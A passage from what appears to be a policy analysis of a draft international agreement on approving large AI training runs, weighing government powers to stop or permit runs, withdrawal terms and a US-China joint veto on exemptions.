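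These are strong reasons to let governments stop a run that the experts have approved. If a government misuses that power, an applicant loses a project and the public may lose a useful model. Letting governments permit a run that the experts have refused is harder to justify, because people in countries that had no vote would share the danger. The risk of excessive zeal counts in favour of that power, and so does Finke's concern about sovereignty, since a country that can never overturn a refusal may leave. The institute's draft discourages leaving by requiring 12 months' notice and the surrender or disabling of large chip clusters, but a powerful country might leave anyway and keep its chips.

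One compromise is to let governments overturn a refusal only by a large majority and with published reasons. The institute's earlier draft came close to this. Ten of the 15 governments could replace the Director-General and then grant the exemption, but they did not have to publish reasons. The November 2025 draft instead requires the United States and China to agree, as its safeguard. Their rivalry should prevent many self-serving exemptions, but each might accept the other's favourite project in return for its own. The other parties could not stop that bargain, because they have no vote on the Council unless its members admit them.
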